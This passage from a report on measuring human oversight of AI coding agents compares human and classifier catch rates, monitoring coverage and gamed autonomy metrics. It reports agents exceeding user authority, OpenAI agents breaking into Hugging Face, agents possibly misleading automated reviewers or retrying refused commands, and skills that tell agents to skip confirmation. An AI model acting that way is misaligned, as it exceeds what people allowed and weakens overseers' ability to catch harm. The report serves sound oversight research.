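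At this ratio, researchers can't follow most of the agents' work action by action. Even if they spent all day watching agents, one at a time, they could watch only about a third of the running time (1 ÷ 3.1 = 32%). They could still review more than a third of the results, because reading a finished change usually takes much less time than producing it.

OpenAI's nearest measure of human involvement is the intervention rate. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier again did the rating, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing either company publishes to a measure of human understanding, but they note that it doesn't distinguish a researcher who read the code and found a flaw from one who saw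 an error message and told the agent to try again.

A change in this rate would also be hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent had clearly improved, so people had less to correct, but these figures don't show whether they were also checking its work less often.

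Companies also publish how much of their code AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues put the share at 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Google adds that its engineers approve the code. This share doesn't measure review, since a person can check every line an agent writes or none of them. The volume of code is more informative. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before in the second quarter of 2026, although the real gain in productivity is unclear. If the hours available for review had stayed the same, each line would have received about an eighth of the review time it did before.

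### What a fuller set of measures would include

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published six months before these disclosures, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, including several about oversight. They wanted to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

The gap between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets can widen or narrow as automation increases. If agents make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, the work needs less oversight, and a company could review less without widening the gap. If agents run ten times as many experiments, each with the same chance of a serious error, the same amount of review leaves a much larger gap. The share of actions that go unreviewed reflects only the oversight that took place, so it would be the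 same whether agents had become safer or more dangerous.

Companies now publish rough counterparts to some of the proposed metrics. *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) relays one such figure from Anthropic's report on its own workforce. The share of agent sessions spent on "meta work", such as managing other agents, building monitors and checking output, rose from 10% to 22% in six months.

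| Metric proposed by Chan and colleagues | Effort for a company | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Least | Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads |
| How researchers divide their time | Least | Share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent on meta work |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Least | Claude Code users' permission settings |
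| Incidents in which AI subverts the research | Somewhat more | Actions blocked at Anthropic, alerts from OpenAI's monitor |
| Retrospectives on how well oversight caught defects | Most | No close match |

The matches are only approximate. Claude's 26% doesn't separate high-stakes decisions from routine ones, so a company could let AI lead a quarter of its work while people still made every important decision. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This is partly reassuring, but an agent that analyses an experiment can still influence the decisions people make from the results.

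Meta work is a poor substitute for a record of researchers' time because it is counted in sessions instead of hours and combines checking an agent's output with setting more agents to work. A rise from 10% to 22% could mean that people are checking much more, or that they have delegated the management of agents to other agents. The permission settings are those of Claude Code users in general, so they don't show what agents inside a laboratory are allowed to do to its training systems.

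The retrospective is probably the most useful metric in the table, though it takes the most work. A company starts with defects it has discovered and traces what human and automated review each one received. It can then report how many defects got through, how serious they were and how long they took to find. This would connect the amount of review to its results, which none of the September figures does. Its weakness, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is delay, because a company can only study defects it has already found.

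They recommend reading the metrics together, because more AI use in high-stakes decisions might be harmless by itself but a serious concern if defects in AI-generated research were rising at the same time. They also accept that some figures are too sensitive to publish, and suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of any published metric would make it limit its use of agents. They propose testing people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

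Fairly few audits could detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. No laboratory has tried the audits, so we don't yet know whether auditors would agree on who had understood enough.

### Less comment per line in open-source AI projects

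The laboratories don't publish how closely their staff read AI-written code, but open-source projects leave a public record. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI software on GitHub, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter's sample contained 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests.

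The study counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines, per 1,000 lines of changed code. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without.

Meanwhile, the share of ordinary pull requests that received a formal human review hardly changed, staying at about 80%. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. A company that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each pull request would have seen almost no change.

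The exception was a group of 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools. By the end of the period, fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review, down from about half in early 2024. The figure was closer to 40% in repositories active throughout, so part of the fall came from changes in which repositories were active.

These review rates are far higher than in Duma and colleagues' study, where about 69% of people's own pull requests had no recorded human review. The samples are very different, though, because Bodkin and colleagues looked only at merged changes in prominent AI projects. Those projects probably have more reviewers and stricter habits than the average GitHub project.

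Comments per line may have fallen because reviewers were spreading about as many comments as before over far more code, rather than because they had become lazier. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If total lines rose by the same factor while comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30% (2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30). This is only a rough check because it combines a median with a pooled average.

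Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, but the rate fell even for pull requests with no sign of AI use. Many of those were probably AI-assisted too, because the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests and treat that figure as a minimum.

### Activity that never reaches the record

All of these measures depend on a record of what the agents did. OpenAI claimed in March 2026 that it monitors more than 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, which is the best-known figure for how complete such a record is. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and had covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months. If the percentage applies to runs, tens of thousands could still have gone unmonitored.

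The more important limit is that the March figure covered only "internal coding" agents, which staff use in their daily work. It did not cover agents in training or under test, which can also take harmful actions. In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models while it secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring coverage.

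*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week external exercise that estimated what fraction of the company's agent activity was monitored and examined whether agents could interfere with the monitoring. The exercise uncovered several new weaknesses.

GovAI recommends that companies report the monitored fraction separately for each type of deployment, which would have made the limits of the 99.9% figure obvious. It knows of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that has published anything about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) puts coverage first among six claims that independent evaluators should test. That order makes sense because even an excellent monitor can't detect problems in activity it never receives.

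Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier for biological risks never ran on a system that collected feedback from contractors and handled about 133 million conversations. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both the classifier's blocking and its record-keeping, so the lack of warnings could be mistaken for a sign that there were no problems. Because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could scan them later, and it found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. Most of these were open-ended conversations rather than agents' actions, but an agent's log could fail in the same way.

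The unreviewed share is almost useless for finding such gaps. Suppose a company's logs contain a million actions, of which 950,000 are unreviewed, and agents outside the logging system take another 100,000 that nobody examines. The true share is about 95.5%, barely above the 95% in the logs, yet the company cannot detect harm from any of the 100,000 missing actions. To find them, it would have to compare the logs with an independent record, such as the computing power its agents used or the changes that appeared in its systems.

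Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. The goal was still in the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The company plans to build central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The goal covers only critical activities, and Anthropic will presumably decide which activities count as critical.

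Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to report incidents and track metrics like those it published in September. It is unclear how much of their evidence the public will see, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early indication. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Their agreement did allow METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

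## How much a human approval is worth

When a person approves an action without reading it, the share of reviewed actions goes up but the risk stays the same. Review is effective only if it stops harm. The catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, measures how often it does:

harmful actions that get through = actions × harmful share × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose people review a million actions, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful actions.

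| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 14% | 14 | 86 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 89% | 89 | 11 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

The unreviewed share is zero in every row, whether the company stops nearly all the harm or almost none.

When people review only some actions, the harmful ones they don't review also get through. If a company's staff review 30% of actions and catch 5% of the harmful ones they see, they stop only 1.5% of all harmful actions, assuming harm is equally common in reviewed and unreviewed actions.

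A safer agent can make up for weak review. If reviewers catch 14% of 100 harmful actions, 86 get through. Halving the share of the agent's actions that are harmful cuts that number to 43. To achieve the same reduction through better review alone, reviewers would have to catch 57%.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

In August 2026, a week before it made auto mode the default, Anthropic published an experiment that measured human and automated catch rates on the same commands. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

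The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
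| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

That is less than chance would predict. If the testers had refused 13.6% of the commands that the classifier allowed, they would have caught about 16 instead of six. Ghanem (2026) describes a likely reason in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI in software security. Researchers first worked it out for ordinary software in the 1980s. Some cases are hard for everyone, so two reviewers tend to miss the same ones, and multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss a case.

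The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier had only flagged commands and left the decision to the tester, together they would have stopped the 137 commands that both caught, or 13%, unless the flags made testers more careful.

Testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, while those who saw one after 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't track the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

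### Whether real users do better

The low refusal rate for permission prompts in ordinary use (3%, against 39% for plans) is weak evidence on its own that many people approve by reflex, although Anthropic interprets it that way. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.01% of prompts, and real users refuse 300 times as many. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it gets, so a high approval rate doesn't have to come from inattention. Plans also give a user more to disagree with than a single command does. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer is known.

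Two differences from real use probably lowered the testers' catch rate. They weren't working in their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong files. They also couldn't recognise the name of a company's live database, as a developer there might. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual.

Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a product decision. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which helps but doesn't make the comparison independent. In a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts lead to careless approval, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

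An independent experiment found people far more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

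One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 approved it. Many users would probably welcome such a call. Excluding it raises the catch rate to about 68%.

Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, which took about 142 seconds in total. Above all, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect more, whereas a real user may go months without seeing a dangerous command. Treating either figure as the human catch rate would therefore be a mistake.

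Yan also tested having software flag actions for a person to decide on. A model reviewed the same 18 actions for another 44 participants, let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions they were sent, so the arrangement caught only 53.9%.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached.

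### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

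These were real users with work to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which could mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode. The systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and 4,000 auto-mode sessions, 96 of which do. The shares are then 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found, yet auto mode has about 50% more harmful sessions. This could happen if auto-mode sessions ran longer and so gave the systems more to flag. The bias could equally run the other way, and Anthropic hasn't published the totals needed to tell which.

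Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for work on live systems, so the manual group may have had more of the dangerous jobs. The two groups may also have differed in experience and type of customer, because auto mode was not yet open to everyone. About half of command-line users had a standing rule that let some commands through, so even in manual sessions some commands ran without anyone reading them first.

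The comparison therefore suggests only that manual approval, in practice, doesn't obviously prevent more harm than the classifier. A stronger test would randomly assign new users a starting mode and count serious harm per session, whether or not the harm was flagged.

### Catch rates of automated reviewers

The 89% is one of several results for automated reviewers, which vary widely. In its earlier article on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an overeager agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's improvements in response cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

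Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks in three categories that use hostile instructions. The second figure drops to 90.2% when it includes other categories, such as destructive deletions, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, is the outlier. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, reach or risk unclear, then judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

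| Test | Cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, data leaks | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after improvements | Synthetic attacks | 7% |
| OpenAI, overeager actions | Synthetic cases | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, tester experiment | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, overeager actions | 52 real cases | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier saw | 160 actions on ambiguous requests | 70.3% |
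| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% |

The results differ partly because the tests count different things. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions were of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The 81% describes the whole system, and the 70.3% describes only the classifier. The whole-system figure matters more to a company because actions that bypass the classifier can also cause harm.

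Most of the difference, though, comes from how hard the cases were. Some commands are clearly dangerous whatever the user asked for, but when a request is ambiguous, the reviewer has to work out what the user meant to allow. Anthropic found that this was the classifier's main weakness on real cases too. Ji and colleagues therefore say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

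The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, nine of which were misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include harm that nobody noticed.

A catch rate is therefore an average over a particular mix of cases. If 80% of a company's harmful actions were clear-cut and 20% ambiguous, a reviewer who caught 89% of the clear-cut ones and 19% of the ambiguous ones would catch 75% overall. With an even split, the same reviewer would catch 54%.

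The reviewer's strictness also matters. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second reconsiders whatever the first flags, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. In the example of a million actions, the quick filter alone would let about seven harmful actions through and block 85,000 harmless ones. The full system would let 17 harmful actions through and block about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 50 of its blocks would stop a harmful action.

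Making a reviewer stricter doesn't help if it can't see what makes an action dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* compared reviewers that see only the text of the request, the command or the conversation with one that also sees a report of what the command did in a restricted trial run. With auto mode, using another company's model as its classifier, 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all and 6.7% with the reviewer that saw the report. In a second set of tasks, each dangerous command was paired with a harmless one that had identical text. A reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands, and one with the report blocked 1%.

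A low rate of successful attacks can also be weak evidence that the reviewer works. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so the models themselves had resisted nearly all the attacks. For an OpenAI model in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

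### Why people stop checking

Permission prompts often leave people as poorly informed as the text-only reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files, and reading such a prompt carefully may not help much.

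Users can stop paying attention to approval prompts because there are too many of them (approval fatigue) or because the machine is usually right (automation complacency). The two are easy to confuse, but complacency can set in even when prompts are few. If a user answers 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, they see a harmful one about once every 100 working days.

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as a system becomes more reliable, its human supervisor gets less practice and the remaining cases get harder. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency. According to Ghanem's summary of their review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training and instructions do little to prevent it. People do watch a machine more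 closely when its reliability varies.

Complacency doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent improves until only one action in 100,000 is harmful, but its users relax and their catch rate falls from 17% to 5%. The number of harmful actions that get through still falls, from 83 per million actions to about 9.5.

A survey of developers fits the finding that knowing about the risk isn't enough. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not reliably different from the 67% among the rest. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% said they often approved without close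 review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These findings are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Still, a company with a low catch rate shouldn't expect much improvement from a security briefing. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line changes in code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without careful review, such as destructive commands and access to secret files.

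For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent's actions depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and the time available. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. This is a problem for tools that offer to turn an approval into a standing rule, since one click by a tired user can then approve many later actions.

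People are also poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. They readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault or misread the evidence of it. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Approvers seldom get such a warning, because most harmful commands look normal until they have run.

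### Sampled audits and careful review

If people can't stay alert through thousands of prompts, a company could have them examine fewer actions more thoroughly. Ghanem proposes letting agents act freely within fixed limits, where mistakes are small and reversible, and auditing a sample of their actions afterwards. Ghanem hypothesizes that, at high volume, this catches more harm than requiring approval for every action. Nobody has tested this yet, and requiring approval would catch more if reviewers' catch rate didn't fall as the volume rose.

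Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so a million approvals at that pace would take about 2,200 hours. In about 1,700 hours, auditors could spend two minutes on each of 50,000 actions. But if 100 of the million actions were harmful, a random sample of that size would contain only about five of them. Auditors who caught 80% of those would find four. Hurried approvers would stop 14 of the 100 at the testers' average rate and five at their worst.

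So random audits are a poor filter, even when the auditors are good. If software could select the riskier actions, so that half of the harmful ones fell within the 50,000 examined, the auditors would find 40. The fixed limits would also have to prevent much of the harm by themselves. The count of actions caught leaves out a further benefit, since an audit can lead a company to correct a faulty rule that would have caused the same harm many more times.

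For irreversible actions, however, an audit comes too late. The case for careful human review beforehand is strong for these actions, partly because they are rare. They made up 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 670 hours, less than a third of the time needed to glance at all million actions.

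None of the experiments above measured this kind of review, in which an expert has time to examine a rare and serious change to a system they know. The 13.6% is therefore a reason to stop relying on routine prompts, but it is weak evidence about whether a database administrator would notice a bad migration. Yan's result is still a warning, because people approved nearly half of the overreach even when a model had sent them only ten actions to consider.

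Ghanem says that for such review to work, the reviewer must be able to do the task unaided and must have enough time and the relevant evidence. The reviewer should also record their own judgement before seeing the AI system's recommendation, because someone who sees it first is likely to adopt its mistakes. Ghanem presents this last point as a hypothesis too, though earlier experiments found that people relied less on a machine when they had to commit to an answer first.

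### Evidence that an approval is real

An approval recorded in a log doesn't show whether anyone read the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons and its collaborators, proposes judging this by how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the prompt names the specific resource that the action will affect. It also suggests occasionally planting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

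Approval time is the easiest of these to measure, but also the most easily misread. An approval after half a second is almost certainly a reflex if the command is ten lines long, but may be reasonable if the command is familiar. An approval after 20 minutes may mean that the user was away. Comparing the times for long or risky requests with those for routine ones is more informative. If the times are the same, users probably aren't reading the requests.

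Edits and refusals show that someone engaged with the request, although they may reflect taste. Their absence is harder to interpret. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it, but this holds only if the operator has seen enough errors. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a person who has approved 500 actions and refused none has most likely never seen a harmful one.

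Planted cases avoid this problem because the company knows how many it planted. It can measure the catch rate directly, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, and take the same precaution of changing only the text of the prompt. It needs a fair number of planted cases, because even if reviewers catch 20 of 100, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

The planted cases also have to resemble real ones. Obviously dangerous commands alone would make reviewers look better than they are, so the set should include ambiguous requests, and the company should report results separately for each type. Reviewers who see a planted case every day will check more carefully than those who see one a year, so frequent tests overstate how well reviewers would do without them. Ghanem regards the extra alertness as a benefit, and it is one as long as the tests continue.

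Hsu and colleagues move an agent to a more autonomous category if the logs show that people approve its actions by reflex, regardless of its settings for human approval. A similar rule would suit the unreviewed share, with actions that people approved without reading counted as unreviewed. The invented company whose staff approved 30,000 actions in May without reading them would then have to report an unreviewed share of 100% instead of 70%.

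## How measures of autonomy are gamed

The invented company's staff approved 30,000 actions unread because a director disliked one percentage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

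The unreviewed share is informative as long as nobody is trying to change it, because it mostly reflects how much people check. Once a team is judged on it, the team will look for the easiest way to change it, which may have nothing to do with checking.

A figure can also lose its meaning without anyone intending it. For example, a new model might join more commands into one line, or an engineer might start logging file reads to help with security investigations. This honest drift differs from manipulation, in which someone changes the work or the counting in order to change the figure. A useful test is whether they would have made the same change if nobody had been tracking the figure, but this is rarely possible to tell from a log. In most of the documented cases below, people wanted fewer interruptions and weren't thinking about a metric.

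### Changing the figure but not the risk

An agent takes 1,000 actions. It takes 900 of them inside a sandbox, where nobody reviews them, and a person reviews the other 100 before they run. The company can report three very different unreviewed shares:

| What the company counts | Calculation | Unreviewed share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| The same actions plus 9,000 file reads that the log used to omit | 9,900 ÷ 10,000 | 99% |
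| Only actions outside the sandbox | 0 ÷ 100 | 0% |

In each case, the agent could do the same damage and the person examined the same 100 actions. A team would prefer the 99% if it wanted to look efficient and the 0% if it wanted to look careful. It could defend either choice, because logging reads is good security practice and many engineers believe sandboxed actions are harmless.

Readers can work out all three figures from the counts (9,000 reads, 900 other sandboxed actions and 100 reviewed actions), but they can't tell what happened from the percentage alone.

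### Teams told to keep unreviewed actions low

The easiest way to lower the unreviewed share is to approve actions without reading them. People in the experiments on human approval did this, although they were not trying to meet a target.

A team can also lower the unreviewed share by bundling many operations into one approval. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and a person reviews 20 of them, so the unreviewed share is 80%. If the agent packs the other 80 into four scripts and the person approves each script, the log contains 24 actions, all reviewed, and the share falls to zero, although the person has made only four more decisions. Agents are documented as often chaining commands together in ordinary work, but doing so to improve a figure is only a possibility. Bundling can be acceptable if the person could realistically have understood the script.

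Teams can also move work into a category that needs no review. This behaviour is documented, as with the OpenAI users whose standing rules allowed any Python command, but doing it to meet a target is only a possibility. The actions that such a rule allows are still unreviewed, so the rule would improve the figure only if the company counted them as reviewed or left them out as "routine". Every team would then have a reason to call its own work routine.

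### Teams told to raise autonomy

Many managers want less human involvement because they see it as a cost. *Agent Autonomy Score*, a guide from the software company VirtusLab, last revised in August 2026, recommends tracking the share of tasks that an agent takes from assignment to merged code without human intervention. Answering the agent's questions and correcting its code both count as interventions. The guide suggests a team-wide target of at least 70%, with monthly goals such as moving from 55% to 62%.

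The simplest way to raise this score is to give the agent easier tasks. VirtusLab expects scores of 90% or more on narrow tasks such as updating documentation, and 40–60% on complex ones such as designing a new feature. An agent that scores 90% on narrow tasks and 50% on complex ones would score 70% overall on an even mix, but 86% if nine in ten tasks were narrow.

The guide warns that this could happen but cites no case of it. It also advises teams to find which types of task score high and design their workflow to favor them, which raises the score in the same way. Giving agents the work they do well is sensible, but the score becomes misleading when the hard tasks go back to people and are no longer counted in the denominator.

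A team can also raise its score by leaving repairs by people uncounted. The score relies on developers to record their own interventions, for instance in a web form. If a developer spends half an hour fixing the agent's code and forgets to fill in the form, the failed task is counted as a success. Repairs made after the merge don't count either. If a team records 70 of 100 tasks as autonomous but people later have to repair 15 of those, the agent finished only 55 unaided. No source here documents a team hiding repairs on purpose, but forgetting to record them would have the same effect.

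VirtusLab also worries that the score could discourage useful human involvement, such as asking a security engineer's opinion on a design, so it counts only unplanned interventions. That is reasonable, but it gives teams a reason to describe any intervention as planned. To prevent this, teams would need to list their planned checkpoints before the task starts.

A team can also meet an autonomy target by switching off the permission prompts. The measured share of unreviewed actions then rises, and the figure is accurate because more actions do go unreviewed. This may be the most dangerous response to such a target, and better counting would not prevent it.

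### Agents that avoid interruptions

An agent's training can have a similar effect to a manager's target. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI optimises its coding agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. Rewarding an agent for finishing without asking questions would increase this pressure, because the agent would score higher for skipping even questions it needed to ask.

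OpenAI watches for attempts by the agent to game its automated reviewer but hasn't published how many it has found, so such gaming in everyday use is possible but not publicly documented. OpenAI's testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving a command, and the company was working to fix them.

To make gaming less likely, OpenAI stops the agent after repeated refusals. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous request 10% of the time and judges each new version independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 27% for three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 65% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that refuses one version will probably refuse a similar one, but the risk still grows with each retry.

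Instructions can also make an agent ask less often. Many agents use "skills", reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches their description. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. Sanko and Tian searched for phrases related to oversight, labelled 2,097 of the passages they found by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

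About 5.8% of the skills (roughly 88,000) contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without confirmation. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in certain circumstances such as automated tests. The 5.8% is more likely too low than too high, because the classifier found only 61% of the loosening instructions in a test set, while 70% of the instructions it flagged did loosen oversight.

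Most instructions that loosen oversight aren't malicious; people wrote them so that a job would run without stopping. Instructions that tighten oversight were 2.7 times as common. But the loosening instructions tend to appear where mistakes could do more damage. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that ran shell commands, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction.

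A few authors have a large influence. Just 1.1% of the distinct instructions that loosen oversight account for half of all appearances of such instructions, and about 93% of edited copies leave the original's oversight instructions unchanged. A team could therefore install a popular skill, see its agents stop less often, and mistake this for greater capability.

Sanko and Tian counted these instructions in files but did not measure what agents did, so the instructions' effect is undocumented. A skill can remove a check that exists only because another instruction asks for it. It can't by itself switch off a permission prompt that the harness enforces, but it can steer the agent around one.

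Companies could screen skills before installing them, but existing tools do this poorly. The better of two open-source security scanners caught 46% of the loosening instructions, and nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong. When the researchers asked the AI model behind that scanner about oversight instead of malice, it caught 61%, and only 29% of its flags were wrong.

### California's disengagement reports

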